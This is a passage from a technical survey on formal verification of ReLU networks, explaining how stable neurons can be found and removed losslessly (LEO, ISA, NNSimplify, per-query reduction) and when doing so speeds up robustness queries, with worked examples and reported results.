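The penalty worked better than deleting neurons on the fully connected networks. It raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points on the shallower network and by 55 on the deeper one, with no loss of accuracy. It let verifiers solve up to 5.9 times as many queries. MN-BaB already solved all 50 queries on the shallower network without the penalty, but the penalty made it 14 times faster, and more than 30 times faster with a loss of about one point of accuracy. Stable pruning did best on the convolutional network, where most neurons were already stable and it could add only about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues attribute its better result there to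 the network's size, since larger networks tend to have more neurons than they need.

The verifiers ran on a single processor core, so these speedups are weak evidence of speed on a GPU. The MNIST radii were at most 0.02, compared with 0.1 in most other experiments. Solved queries include both proofs and counterexamples, so their number can rise even if the network becomes less robust.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) gives an example of how a weak network can have a short average verification time. Liu, Zhao and colleagues train neurons to behave consistently under perturbation. On one network at a radius of 0.3, their method kept more than half of the neurons stable, while the competing methods kept virtually none. Yet the average verification time was shorter for an adversarially trained network, because the verifier quickly found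 that it violated many of the properties. Liu and colleagues' network was harder to refute, and the verifier could not confirm all of its properties in time.

The best neurons to remove also depend on the kind of perturbation. In *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse the stability and variance of neurons under changes of brightness and contrast. A brightness change moves all pixels by the same amount, so positive and negative weights partly cancel, and a first-layer neuron shifts by at most ε·|Σwᵢ| instead of ε·Σ|wᵢ|. For the example neuron, the half-width falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and the range becomes [0.065, 0.125], so the neuron is stable. A method that removed it because it is unstable under pixel-wise changes would lose accuracy for no benefit.

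A verifier can also exploit stability without changing the network, which avoids retraining and any loss of accuracy. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method that looks for stable neurons during the search. Each time the verifier splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case, each case covers fewer inputs, and a neuron that was unstable over the whole box may be stable over those inputs. The verifier can then treat that neuron as linear in that part of the search.

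## Removing neurons proved stable, without changing the output

Deleting a neuron that is inactive for every input the network can receive does not change the output. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy and adversarial examples stay the same. Proving that no input activates the neuron is the hard part, and it is itself a verification problem. The pruning rule of Xiao and colleagues instead deletes neurons that are nearly always inactive on the training images, and it accepts a small change in the output.

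### Equality over a domain

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines two networks as equivalent if they give the same output for every real-valued input, and as locally equivalent over a domain D if they give the same output for every input in D. For MNIST, D is the set of images whose 784 pixel values all lie in [0, 1]. Local equivalence is enough in practice because every real image lies in D.

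Without a bounded input domain, almost no neurons could be removed. A first-layer neuron with any nonzero weight would be active for some inputs and inactive for others, because its weighted sum can grow without limit in both directions. Restricting each input to [0, 1] bounds the sum, so the neuron may be stable.

The example neuron from the first section has the range [−0.435, 0.565] over that domain, so it is clearly unstable there, although its range around one image, [−0.005, 0.195], only just included zero. The range over the whole domain has width Σ|wᵢ|, five times the width for a robustness query with ε = 0.1, so far fewer neurons are stable over the domain than around a single image. But an engineer has to find the stable neurons only once and can then use the smaller network for every image.

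### The stability test

From the second layer on, a neuron's range depends on which combinations of outputs the earlier layers can produce. Serra and colleagues describe those layers with the same MILP constraints that a verifier uses, then solve two programs over x in D to find the maximum and minimum of each neuron's pre-activation. The neuron is always inactive if the maximum is at or below 0, and always active if the minimum is at or above 0.

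The solver can usually stop before it finds a neuron's exact maximum pre-activation, because only the sign of that maximum matters. An upper bound below zero proves that the neuron is always inactive, and a single input with a positive pre-activation proves that it is not always inactive. Looser bounds, such as those from interval arithmetic, would also be safe, but they can miss stable neurons.

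A network with N hidden neurons may need 2N of these programs, and the programs for later layers contain the binary variables of all earlier layers. In the 2020 experiments, the second of two hidden layers took most of the running time.

### The LEO algorithm

The algorithm that uses these tests is called LEO, for Lossless Expressiveness Optimization. It goes through the hidden layers from first to last and changes each one as follows:

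1. Delete every neuron that is always inactive. Also delete every neuron without incoming weights, as after weight pruning.
2. Delete an always active neuron if its weights are a linear combination of the weights of other always active neurons in the layer, and let those neurons take over its role.
3. If only always active neurons remain in the layer, remove the whole layer and connect its two neighbours directly.
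4. If the layer's output is constant, the whole network is constant over D. Replace all the hidden layers with that constant output.

Step 2, the merge, works because an always active neuron is a linear function of its inputs. Take three neurons with two inputs between 0 and 1:

- w₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = 1
- w₂ = (0, 1), b₂ = 2
- w₃ = (1, 1), b₃ = 5

All three are always active, and w₃ = w₁ + w₂. The outputs are h₁ = x₁ + 1, h₂ = x₂ + 2 and h₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 5, so

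h₃ = (h₁ − 1) + (h₂ − 2) + 5 = h₁ + h₂ + 2.

The third neuron carries no information that the other two lack. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ on the three outputs and bias c. Substituting for h₃ gives

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + c = (v₁ + v₃)h₁ + (v₂ + v₃)h₂ + (c + 2v₃).

With v = (0.5, −1, 2) and c = 0.1, the new weights are 2.5 and 1 and the new bias is 4.1. On the input (0.3, 0.6), the old version computes 0.65 − 2.6 + 11.8 + 0.1 = 9.95 and the new one computes 3.25 + 2.6 + 4.1 = 9.95.

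In general, if w₃ = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂, removing h₃ adds α₁v₃ and α₂v₃ to the next layer's weights on h₁ and h₂, and v₃·(b₃ − α₁b₁ − α₂b₂) to its bias. The proof in the 2020 paper subtracts α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ from b₃, but the algorithm listing adds it. Adding it would make the correction in the example 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 2, and the next neuron's pre-activation 21.95 instead of 9.95. The listing in the 2021 follow-up paper has the correct sign.

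Step 3 joins two layers by matrix multiplication. If the fully active layer has weights W and biases b, and the next layer has weights V and biases c, then removing the fully active layer leaves a next layer that takes the removed layer's inputs directly, with weights VW and biases Vb + c.

### What LEO removed

Serra and colleagues trained 31 MNIST networks for each combination of layer width and L1 penalty strength λ. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, and λ took three values. The table gives averages, with removed and always active neurons shown as shares of all hidden neurons.

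| Neurons per layer | λ | Accuracy | Removed | Always active but kept | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 96.68% | 0% | 0% | 28 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 29 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% | 22% | 19.8% | 28 |
| 50 | 0 | 97.62% | 0% | 0% | 112 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 106 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% | 29.4% | 39.9% | 103 |
| 100 | 0 | 98.00% | 0% | 0% | 385 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 456 |
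| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% | 30.8% | 46.7% | 421 |

Without the penalty, no neurons could be removed. A mild penalty shrinks the weights until the biases determine the neurons' signs. It made 8 to 15% of the neurons removable and slightly improved accuracy. A penalty five times as strong roughly doubled or tripled the removable share, but accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than with no penalty.

Every neuron that LEO removed was always inactive. The merge, which requires always active neurons with linearly dependent weight vectors, never applied, even in the last row, where nearly half of the neurons were always active. Dependence was unlikely in both layers. In the first layer, about 36 neurons were always active and their weight vectors had 784 entries each. So few vectors of that length are almost never dependent. In the second layer, about 58 neurons were always active, and their weight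 vectors had about 63 entries, one for each remaining first-layer neuron. A merge would have been certain only with more always active neurons than entries. Serra and colleagues suggest training the network so that its weight vectors become dependent or its biases negative.

The running time roughly quadrupled with each doubling of the width. At 100 neurons per layer, LEO took about seven minutes per network on a laptop processor, which made larger networks impractical.

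### One search for all neurons

In 2021 Serra and colleagues replaced the separate tests with a single search, called ISA (Identifying Stable Activations). LEO's 2N programs are nearly identical, since they share their constraints and differ only in the neuron whose pre-activation they maximise or minimise. It is also much easier to show that a neuron is unstable than that it is stable. Two inputs are enough, one that activates the neuron and one that doesn't. ISA therefore looks for inputs that rule out as many neurons as possible:

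1. Run all the training images through the network on a GPU, which takes a few seconds. Let P be the set of neurons that no image activated and Q the set that every image activated. All other neurons are unstable.
2. Set up one MILP for the whole network, with x anywhere in D. Give each neuron in P a variable p ≤ z and each neuron in Q a variable q ≤ 1 − z, where z is the neuron's usual binary variable. Maximise the sum of all the p and q. This sum counts the neurons that x puts into a state not seen before.
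3. Whenever the solver finds an input with a positive count, take the neurons concerned out of P or Q.
4. When the solver proves that the maximum is 0, stop. No input in D can show a new state, so the neurons left in P are always inactive and those left in Q are always active.

For example, three neurons with a single input x in [0, 1] might have pre-activations x − 0.5, x + 1 and x − 2. If the training inputs are 0.6 and 0.9, both activate the first two neurons but not the third, so P contains the third neuron and Q contains the first two. The solver might then find x = 0.2, which makes the first neuron inactive, so ISA removes it from Q. No x in [0, 1] deactivates the second neuron or activates the third, so the maximum is now 0 and both are stable.

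Re-solving the program after each discovery would take at most N + 1 solver runs. ISA needs only one, because Gurobi can call a user's function each time it finds a solution. The function sets p or q to zero for every state that has appeared so far, and the search continues. The solver has to complete an exhaustive proof only once, at the end.

Any input x in D gives a valid solution of the MILP, since running the network on x determines all the other variables. ISA takes x from the solution to the relaxed program at each search node. The relaxation may be inaccurate, but this x is optimized to put many neurons into new states, so it tends to be more useful than a random input.

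LEO++, the matching version of LEO, makes all the changes to a layer at once instead of neuron by neuron, and first checks whether the whole layer can be removed.

#### Speed and size

On CIFAR-10, the median speedup over LEO's method of finding stable neurons was 183-fold, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it was 137-fold. For MNIST, the paper gives a median of 83 in the introduction and 100 in the main results. The 100 covers only networks with two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 400 neurons, with medians of 77, 153 and 193 respectively. The appendix also includes deeper networks and gives 81, so the introduction's 83 probably describes nearly the same set. The pass over the training images accounts for part of the gain. On the smallest networks, ISA was 3.2 times faster with it than without it.

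The speedup allowed Serra and colleagues to compress networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each or two of 800, whereas LEO had stopped at two of 100. They kept enlarging the networks until most MNIST runs for at least one setting reached the three-hour time limit. The method's runtime is still exponential in the worst case.

### How much the L1 penalty makes removable

Serra and colleagues trained five networks for each architecture and each value of λ. The values ranged from some that improved accuracy to some that reduced it. The table shows a selection. "2 × 100" means two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and accuracy is given first without the penalty, then with it.

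| Network | λ | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time (s) | Timed out, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | 0.0002 | 97.92% → 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 | 0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 100 | 0.0003 | 97.92% → 97.64% | 24% | 40% | 3.8 | 0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 800 | 0.000075 | 98.21% → 98.23% | 12% | 22% | 1,300 | 0 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.0002 | 98.06% → 98.1% | 18% | 32% | 3,000 | 1 |
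| CIFAR-10, 2 × 100 | 0.00005 | 54.3% → 53.6% | 31% | 56% | 13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 100 | 0.00005 | 53.7% → 53.8% | 22% | 32% | 13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 800 | 0.00005 | 60.3% → 58.3% | 23% | 50% | 240 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 100 | 0.00005 | 53% → 54% | 13% | 16% | 30 | 0 |

Without the penalty, again no classifier had any removable neurons. The penalty improved accuracy in 17 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in 14 of them some of the more accurate networks could also be made smaller.

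According to the paper's summary, about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections can be removed on MNIST without changing accuracy. The figures in its tables are slightly lower. Networks that matched the accuracy of those without the penalty lost up to 18% of their neurons and 32% of their connections. Allowing a 0.1-point drop in accuracy raises these figures to 21% and 37%.

For CIFAR-10, the paper reports that up to 56% of the connections can be removed with a penalty that does not worsen accuracy. But those networks reached 53.6% accuracy, compared with 54.3% without the penalty, and variation between training runs would not explain a difference that large. The three-layer networks lost 32% of their connections without becoming less accurate. All these networks are weak classifiers because fully connected layers are poorly suited to photographs.

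The share of connections removed is larger than the share of neurons removed because the first layer has most of the connections. In the 2 × 100 network for CIFAR-10, about 97% of the connections lead from the 3,072 input values to the first layer. For the network to lose 56% of its connections, about 56 of the roughly 62 neurons removed must have been in the first layer.

Among the 2 × 100 networks that could be compressed, the less accurate ones tended to have more removable neurons. A linear fit explained 69% of the variation on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. Once the penalty is strong enough to make neurons removable, strengthening it further mostly makes the networks smaller but less accurate.

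The penalty also lengthened the search. On the 2 × 800 MNIST networks, ISA took 38 seconds without the penalty and 1,300 seconds at λ = 0.000075. Without the penalty, the training images had probably put nearly every neuron in both states, which left little to prove. For the 5 × 100 CIFAR-10 networks at λ = 0.00015, four of the five runs reached the three-hour limit. The averages leave out runs that timed out, so they understate the times for deep networks.

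#### Autoencoders

Removing entire layers, as in step 3 of LEO, seemed unlikely in 2020 unless the domain was very small. In 2021 Serra and colleagues found it possible in autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. Their autoencoders had three hidden layers, for example of 100, 10 and 100 neurons. At λ = 0.0002, all hidden layers were completely stable in three or four of the five networks for each architecture, and LEO++ could remove about 90% or more of the neurons.

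These autoencoders had probably learned very little. The mean squared error of the 100-10-100 network had risen from 0.045 to 0.077. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network that always produced the average MNIST image would have an error of about 0.067. At λ = 0.00002, the error was 0.047 and 13% of the neurons could be removed.

### Connections that magnitude pruning would keep

A neuron that is always inactive can have large weights. For example, a neuron with weights 0.9 and −0.8, bias −1, and inputs between 0 and 1 has a pre-activation of at most −0.1, so it can be removed with all its connections. Magnitude pruning ranks individual weights by size and ignores the bias, so it would keep both weights until it had removed almost all the others.

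Serra and colleagues checked how often this happens by finding where the connections that disappear with the always inactive neurons ranked by absolute value. In networks of every size and at every penalty strength, magnitude pruning would have removed some of these connections only after 99% of all the weights. If magnitude pruning removed as many connections as the exact method, it would keep on average 18% of those the exact method removes, or 10% of all connections in the network, and would instead remove others that may affect the output.

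Serra and colleagues compared counts of connections and did not report how much the misplaced removals reduced accuracy. Redundant networks often lose little accuracy from such removals, as Guidotti and colleagues showed on MNIST. The two methods also combine well, since an engineer can first remove what is provably useless and then prune the rest by size.

### Relying on the training images alone

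ISA's first step is quick even for networks that are far too large for a MILP solver, so Serra and colleagues tried stopping there and treating every neuron in P and Q as stable. On average, this labelled 32% of neurons as stable in the MNIST classifiers, 41% in the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 42% in the CIFAR-100 classifiers. On the test images, 1.16% of the neurons labelled stable turned out to be unstable for MNIST, 0.60% for CIFAR-10 and 1.19% for CIFAR-100.

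These error rates are lower limits, because the test images resemble the training images, while the domain [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴ also contains noise, inverted digits and every adversarial example. A neuron that stays inactive on 70,000 ordinary digits may become active on one of these other inputs. The error hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images, but the smaller network may differ from the original on the inputs that a robustness query covers.

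Serra and colleagues used this shortcut on LeNet, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. About 11% of the neurons appeared to be always inactive both without the penalty, where test accuracy was 68.7%, and at λ = 0.000175, where it was 70.0%. These neurons can't be deleted from a convolutional layer, because each one shares its weights with the neurons at other positions. Their outputs can only be replaced with zero.

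A compromise is to prove stability over a smaller set of inputs. Over [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, the pixel values can sum to anything from 0 to 784, but the sums for real MNIST digits fall in a much narrower range. Constraining the sum to between 15 and 320 shortened the search in about 70% of cases and reduced the geometric mean running time by 17.7%. Serra and colleagues preferred this to limiting individual pixels, which would have excluded shifted or rotated digits.

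### The same idea with Marabou

The test does not require a MILP solver. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, built a tool, NNSimplify, that can use any exact verifier, and they tested it with Marabou. It looks for neurons whose output is always zero:

1. Evaluate the network on random inputs, and drop every neuron that ever gives a nonzero output from the list of candidates.
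2. For each remaining candidate, cut off all the later layers, make the candidate the network's only output, and ask the verifier whether any input makes it nonzero.
3. Delete the neurons for which the answer is no, and then any neurons left without incoming or outgoing connections.

Cutting off the later layers keeps the queries small, and they can run in parallel on different machines. In an example from the paper, two neurons, v₂ and v₃, always have equal outputs, and a third neuron, v₄, computes v₂ − v₃. All the weights have the same absolute value, so magnitude pruning cannot distinguish between them. The verifier finds that v₄ is always zero. Once v₄ is removed, v₂ and v₃ have no outgoing connections and can be removed too.

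Gokulanathan and colleagues tested the 45 ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons across six hidden layers. Of the 13,500 hidden neurons, 1,069 stayed inactive on all 20,000 random inputs given to their network, which made them candidates for removal. The verifier Marabou then checked each candidate with a four-hour time limit. It proved that 535 could be removed without changing the output, found inputs that activated 15, and timed out on the other 519.

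On average, 4% of the neurons could be removed. In most networks this was between 11 and 15 of the 300 neurons, and in the best case it was 29, or about 10%. Many of the undecided candidates were probably removable too, since only 15 of the 550 decided ones were not. The timeouts alone used more than 2,000 hours of machine time.

Random inputs worked well as a filter here because the input has only five dimensions, but they would do worse on images. Suppose a first-layer neuron has 784 weights, all of absolute value a. Over [0, 1] its pre-activation can move up to 392a from the middle of its range, but for uniformly random pixels its standard deviation is only about 8a. Random images would almost never bring such a neuron near either end of its range, so many unstable neurons would stay on the list. Training images vary more, which is a good reason for ISA to use them.

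The proofs have a small gap. Marabou cannot take v ≠ 0 as a condition, so Gokulanathan and colleagues checked whether a neuron's output v could reach 0.01. Ruling this out proves only that the output stays below 0.01, so it could still be above zero. They tried several thresholds on one network and removed almost the same neurons each time. Neurons seemed to be either always zero or able to reach large values, so the gap probably made no difference. Testing the pre-activation instead, as LEO does, closes the gap, because an always inactive neuron's maximum pre-activation is usually clearly below zero.

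### Later work

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) extends NNSimplify and also uses Marabou. Besides neurons that are always zero, it covers phase redundancy, where a neuron never switches between active and inactive, and other kinds of redundancy that depend on a neuron's effect on later layers or the final result. A relaxed version removes more neurons but allows a bounded error.

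*Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) removes always active neurons, which LEO nearly always had to keep, one at a time by multiplying their weights into the next layer. That layer then needs direct connections to the removed neuron's inputs, so it no longer reads only from the layer before it.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) avoids these extra connections by merging the always active neurons into a smaller set, whose size depends on the width of the next layer. The merge doesn't require any linear dependence. If the next layer has ten neurons, it receives only ten weighted sums from the always active neurons, however many there are, and ten new neurons can compute these sums directly. Each new neuron needs a bias large enough to keep it active throughout the domain, and the next layer's bias then subtracts it. In the 2 × 100 networks that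 LEO compressed under the stronger penalty, the 58 always active neurons of the second layer feed an output layer of ten, so ten neurons could replace them.

The method uses fast bound propagation instead of a MILP and merges neurons that are stable over the inputs of a single query. The merge is valid over any domain on which the neurons are stable.

The most recent extension, *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), shifts biases to make unstable neurons stable and then merges neurons with redundant activation patterns. It chooses the neurons by how they behave on inputs sampled from the domain, so it largely but not exactly preserves the output. The method needs no retraining, and most of its computation goes into tightening the neurons' bounds, which many users do anyway. It made Gurobi-style optimisation over trained networks 40 to 50% faster on problems of choosing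 between alternative designs of an industrial process. According to the paper, compression needs care when the problem has constraints besides the network, as these did.

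## When removing stable neurons speeds up a query

LEO and ISA look for neurons that are stable over the whole input domain, while a robustness query covers only a small box around one image. A neuron that is always active or always inactive over the domain behaves the same way in the box, so one proof over the domain can be reused for every later query.

The box does have to lie inside the domain, so the verifier must clip it to [0, 1]. A neuron with a weight of −1 on a single pixel and a bias of −0.05 has a pre-activation of at most −0.05 for pixel values in [0, 1], so LEO would delete it. But if the pixel is black and ε is 0.1, the unclipped box includes a pixel value of −0.1, at which the pre-activation is 0.05 and the neuron is active. Clipping excludes no real images, since none have pixel values outside that range.

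The converse fails, since far more neurons are stable around a single image than over the domain, as the previous section noted. In the MNIST classifier of Xiao and colleagues, about 68% of the neurons were stable around an average test image with adversarial training alone, and about 89% with the L1 penalty added. Serra and colleagues found no removable neurons in their MNIST classifiers trained without the penalty, and 12 to 24% in the penalised ones described above. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

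### What the verifier already does

An exact verifier already omits the binary variable of any neuron that it can show to be stable, whether the neuron is stable over the whole domain or only in the box. Deleting a neuron beforehand therefore usually saves no branching. It saves the work around the branching:

- The verifier no longer has to compute the neuron's limits in every query, which can take one or two linear programs.
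- A GPU verifier multiplies smaller matrices.
- If the neuron was always active, its equation and variable leave the MILP.

Removing a stable neuron saves branching when the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it stable. The small box makes this less common by tightening the bounds. In the example from the first section, a neuron adds x′ + 2 and 2 − x′ with a bias of −3.5, so its true value is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5] over the domain [0, 1], but [0.3, 0.7] over a box from 0.4 to 0.6, which proves the neuron active. With a bias of −3.9, the true value would be 0.1 and the computed range over the same box would be [−0.1, 0.3], so the verifier would add an unnecessary binary variable.

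Loose bounds are mainly a problem in later layers. On the MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues, plain interval arithmetic could more than double the count of unstable neurons in the third layer. An improved version overcounted by up to 36.8% in that layer and by less than 0.4% in the first two.

Better limits also take longer to compute. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 fully connected MNIST networks and computed the neurons' limits with MILPs, with linear programs and with a simple formula. They used each set of limits in verification problems at a radius of 0.18, allowing an hour for each problem. The linear programs gave limits close to the exact ones, and on networks with two layers of 800 neurons they led to better verification results than the exact limits. On shallow networks,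 even the simple formula did well. The exact limits worked best on the deepest networks, but ISA is slow on those networks, so a proof over the domain is hardest to get where it could save the most branching.

A verifier also cannot close the gap by finding every stable neuron itself. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that removes the neurons it can prove inactive before solving each query. It finds them with α-CROWN, the bound propagation method in α,β-CROWN that also optimises the slopes of the relaxation. Finding all the inactive neurons would need an exact method, which is almost the same as solving the original problem.

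### Rebuilding the network for each query

Since most stable neurons are stable only around one image, an engineer can shrink the network separately for each query. Zhong, Wang and Khoo do this in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, using the merge described in the previous section:

1. Run CROWN, a fast bound propagation method, over the query's box.
2. Delete every neuron that CROWN shows to be inactive.
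3. Starting from the last hidden layer and working backwards, replace the always active neurons of each layer with at most as many new ones as the next layer has neurons.
4. Give the smaller network to the verifier.

If a layer has m neurons, k of them always active, and the next layer has n, the merge in the third step leaves m − k + n neurons, so it helps only if k is larger than n. The order of merging therefore matters. Starting from the output layer, which is small (often ten neurons), shrinks the last hidden layer a lot, and the layer before it then feeds a layer that is already small.

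In the paper's example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed five hidden neurons. One is always inactive, three are always active and one, with output h, is unstable. Substituting the always active neurons into the two outputs gives

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − h and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + h.

Two new neurons can compute the linear parts. The part for y₂ lies between 3 and 11, so its neuron is always active. The part for y₁ can fall to −1, so its neuron gets an extra bias of 1, which the output layer subtracts. The hidden layer now has three neurons instead of five, and the outputs are the same for every input in the box.

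Zhong and colleagues also rewrite convolutional and residual networks (networks in which some connections skip layers) as fully connected ones. They tested twelve networks with α,β-CROWN and with PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that runs on a CPU. They also tested eight of the twelve with VeriNet, another exact verifier. They used about 30 queries per network and left out any with a known counterexample, so the results cover only proofs. The table shows six of the networks, with times in average seconds per query.

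| Network | Neurons | Neurons left | Reduction time | α,β-CROWN, before → after | PRIMA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 0.14 | 100.5 → 89.8 | 299.9 → 281.8 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,064 | 3,251 | 0.32 | 43.3 → 26.2 | 352.7 → 75.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideKW | 6,244 | 567 | 0.28 | 13.5 → 11.8 | 53.8 → 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4b | 14,436 | 7,607 | 0.64 | 39.3 → 30.8 | 912.4 → 757.9 |
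| CIFAR-100, medium | 55,460 | 2,395 | 1.25 | 23.0 → 9.3 | all timed out → 136.0 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3.50 | 14.3 → 5.7 | all timed out → 243.9 |

Reduction shrank the twelve networks by an average factor of 10.6. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster on the reduced networks, and its timeouts fell from 24 to 13 out of 359 queries. It was still faster on every network when the reduction time was included.

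A speedup of 1.52 is small for a network a tenth of the size. α,β-CROWN would probably have identified nearly all the removed neurons as stable anyway, since its bounds are usually at least as tight as CROWN's, so the gain must come mainly from smaller matrices. Zhong and colleagues note that, after the first pass, α,β-CROWN propagates bounds only for the outputs, so the number of hidden neurons affects it less. PRIMA's bound computation grows with the cube of the layer width, which explains its fivefold speedup on WideKW, compared with 14% for α,β-CROWN. Turning convolutions into dense matrices also loses some speed, and changing the network can lead the verifier to branch on different neurons.

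VeriNet proved 25.9% more properties with the reduction, 102 instead of 81, but 18 of the 21 extra proofs come from two networks that it could not read in their original form. On the six networks that it could run in both forms, the reduction added three proofs. The reported speedup of 3.29 times on large networks is based on a single network, the medium one for CIFAR-100.

Finding the stable neurons with α-CROWN took 6 to 22 times as long as with CROWN. It left 9% fewer neurons on the 6 × 256 network and less than 4% fewer on the others, so CROWN was the better choice. The size of the input box matters more than the choice of method, because a smaller radius makes more neurons stable.

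Merging always-active neurons can increase the number of nonzero weights in a pruned network. Suppose 150 such neurons take 200 inputs and feed 100 neurons, and 90% of the weights are zero, scattered at random. There are then 150 × 20 + 100 × 15 = 4,500 nonzero weights. Merging replaces the 150 neurons with 100 new ones, each a combination of about 15 old ones, with nonzero weights on about 159 of the 200 inputs. The total rises to roughly 16,000, more than three times the original number. A GPU verifier that uses dense matrices still gains from having 50 fewer neurons. A MILP solver may be slower after the merge because it benefits from zero weights, so deleting only the inactive neurons is safer when using one.

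### Merging neurons that are only similar

Some methods shrink the network further by not requiring the reduced network to match the original exactly. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons in a layer that have almost the same output for a given input, and adds an error bound large enough to cover the differences. Such neurons are common with the sigmoid function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If the reduced network cannot reach an unsafe output, neither can the original.

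*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of merge when producing formal proofs. It groups neurons with similar limits, and a proof for the smaller network again holds for the original. But an unsafe output of the merged network may come only from the added error, so a failed proof does not settle whether the original is safe. With the reduction of Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, a counterexample for the reduced network is also one for the original, so an exact verifier still gives exact answers for the original network.

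### Neurons that become stable during the search

Reducing a network before the search cannot remove neurons that become stable only after the verifier has split others. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* gives an example in which fixing the state of one neuron makes two others inactive, so the verifier can skip the branches in which they are active. The paper reports a 12-fold improvement in performance, partly on a new benchmark of its own. Each neuron that becomes stable in this way halves the worst-case search below that point, as Zhou and colleagues note, whereas deleting a neuron already identified as stable does not.

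Some unstable neurons don't need a binary variable either. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show this for the last hidden layer. The verifier minimises the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score. If a neuron's output h has a positive weight in that gap, the minimisation pushes h down to the larger of 0 and the neuron's input y, which is exactly the ReLU, so the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y are enough. Only neurons with a negative weight, about half on average, need the binary variable. *SART* also proves that, assuming P ≠ NP, binary variables can't be dropped this way in earlier layers.

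The LayerABS verifier avoids this restriction by treating each layer in turn as the last one while it computes bounds. The resulting tight bounds make more neurons stable in later layers. To find each bound, the verifier minimises or maximises a weighted sum, and each unstable neuron needs a binary variable for only one of the two, depending on the sign of its weight. With 20 unstable neurons, 10 of each sign, the two searches have at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 leaves in total. If all 20 have the same sign, one search can have more than a million. The size of the search therefore depends on which weights a pruning method removes as well as how many.

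In the best cases, LayerABS cut verification time by 58.3% compared with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues and by 66.7% compared with β-CROWN. β-CROWN is an older GPU verifier than those that now win competitions.

### How many queries repay the analysis

An analysis over the whole domain takes time once and saves time in every query afterwards. If the analysis takes T seconds and each query becomes s seconds shorter on average, it pays off after

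N = T / s

queries. Badilla and colleagues kept the time for computing limits separate from the verification time for this reason, since its importance depends on how often someone solves the resulting models.

As an illustration, take the MNIST network with two layers of 800 neurons, for which ISA needed 1,300 seconds and could remove 12% of the neurons. Suppose that a query takes 20 seconds on the original network and 18 on the compressed one. These query times are invented for the example. Then

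N = 1,300 / 2 = 650 queries.

Removing the stable neurons would save 20,000 seconds over all 10,000 MNIST test images, or 18,700 after subtracting the analysis time. That is a little over five hours out of nearly 56. If each query became only 0.1 seconds shorter, it would take 13,000 queries to make up for the analysis time, more than the test set contains.

T should include the time spent on analyses that fail. ISA runs one search for all neurons, so if it reaches its time limit, it has proved nothing about the neurons still on its lists. On the MNIST networks with five layers of 100 neurons, one of five runs hit the three-hour limit and the other four averaged 3,000 seconds. The total is 22,800 seconds for four usable results, or 5,700 seconds each. At two seconds saved per query, an analysis breaks even after 2,850 queries. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the proof of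 stability applies only to the weights that ISA analysed.

The saving s is harder to measure when queries time out. A query that times out on both networks saves nothing, and one that times out on the original network but is proved on the reduced one saves an unknown amount. It is better to count these extra proofs separately. Zhong and colleagues, for example, exclude from their average times the 11 queries that α,β-CROWN could finish only on the reduced network.

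When the reduction is redone for each query, it has to save more time than it takes on that query, however many queries there are. It took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds in those experiments, and it would slow down a query that could finish in two seconds without it on the large CIFAR-100 network. The reduction still helped with fairly quick queries. Within ten seconds, α,β-CROWN proved 32.9% of the properties with it and 18.3% without.

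If an engineer already reduces the network for each query, first looking for neurons that are stable over the whole domain adds little. The CROWN pass for each query usually finds the same neurons, and the entire reduction took a third of a second on the MNIST network with 48,064 neurons. Deleting neurons earlier could save only about that much time on each query, apart from any gain from the few neurons that CROWN's bounds miss.

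## Which network the proof covers

Deleting stable neurons leaves a network's output unchanged, so a proof about the smaller network also covers the original. Zeroing weights, grafting and most kinds of neuron removal change the output. A proof about a network modified in one of these ways holds only for that network, and the original can fail on an input that the modified network provably handles.

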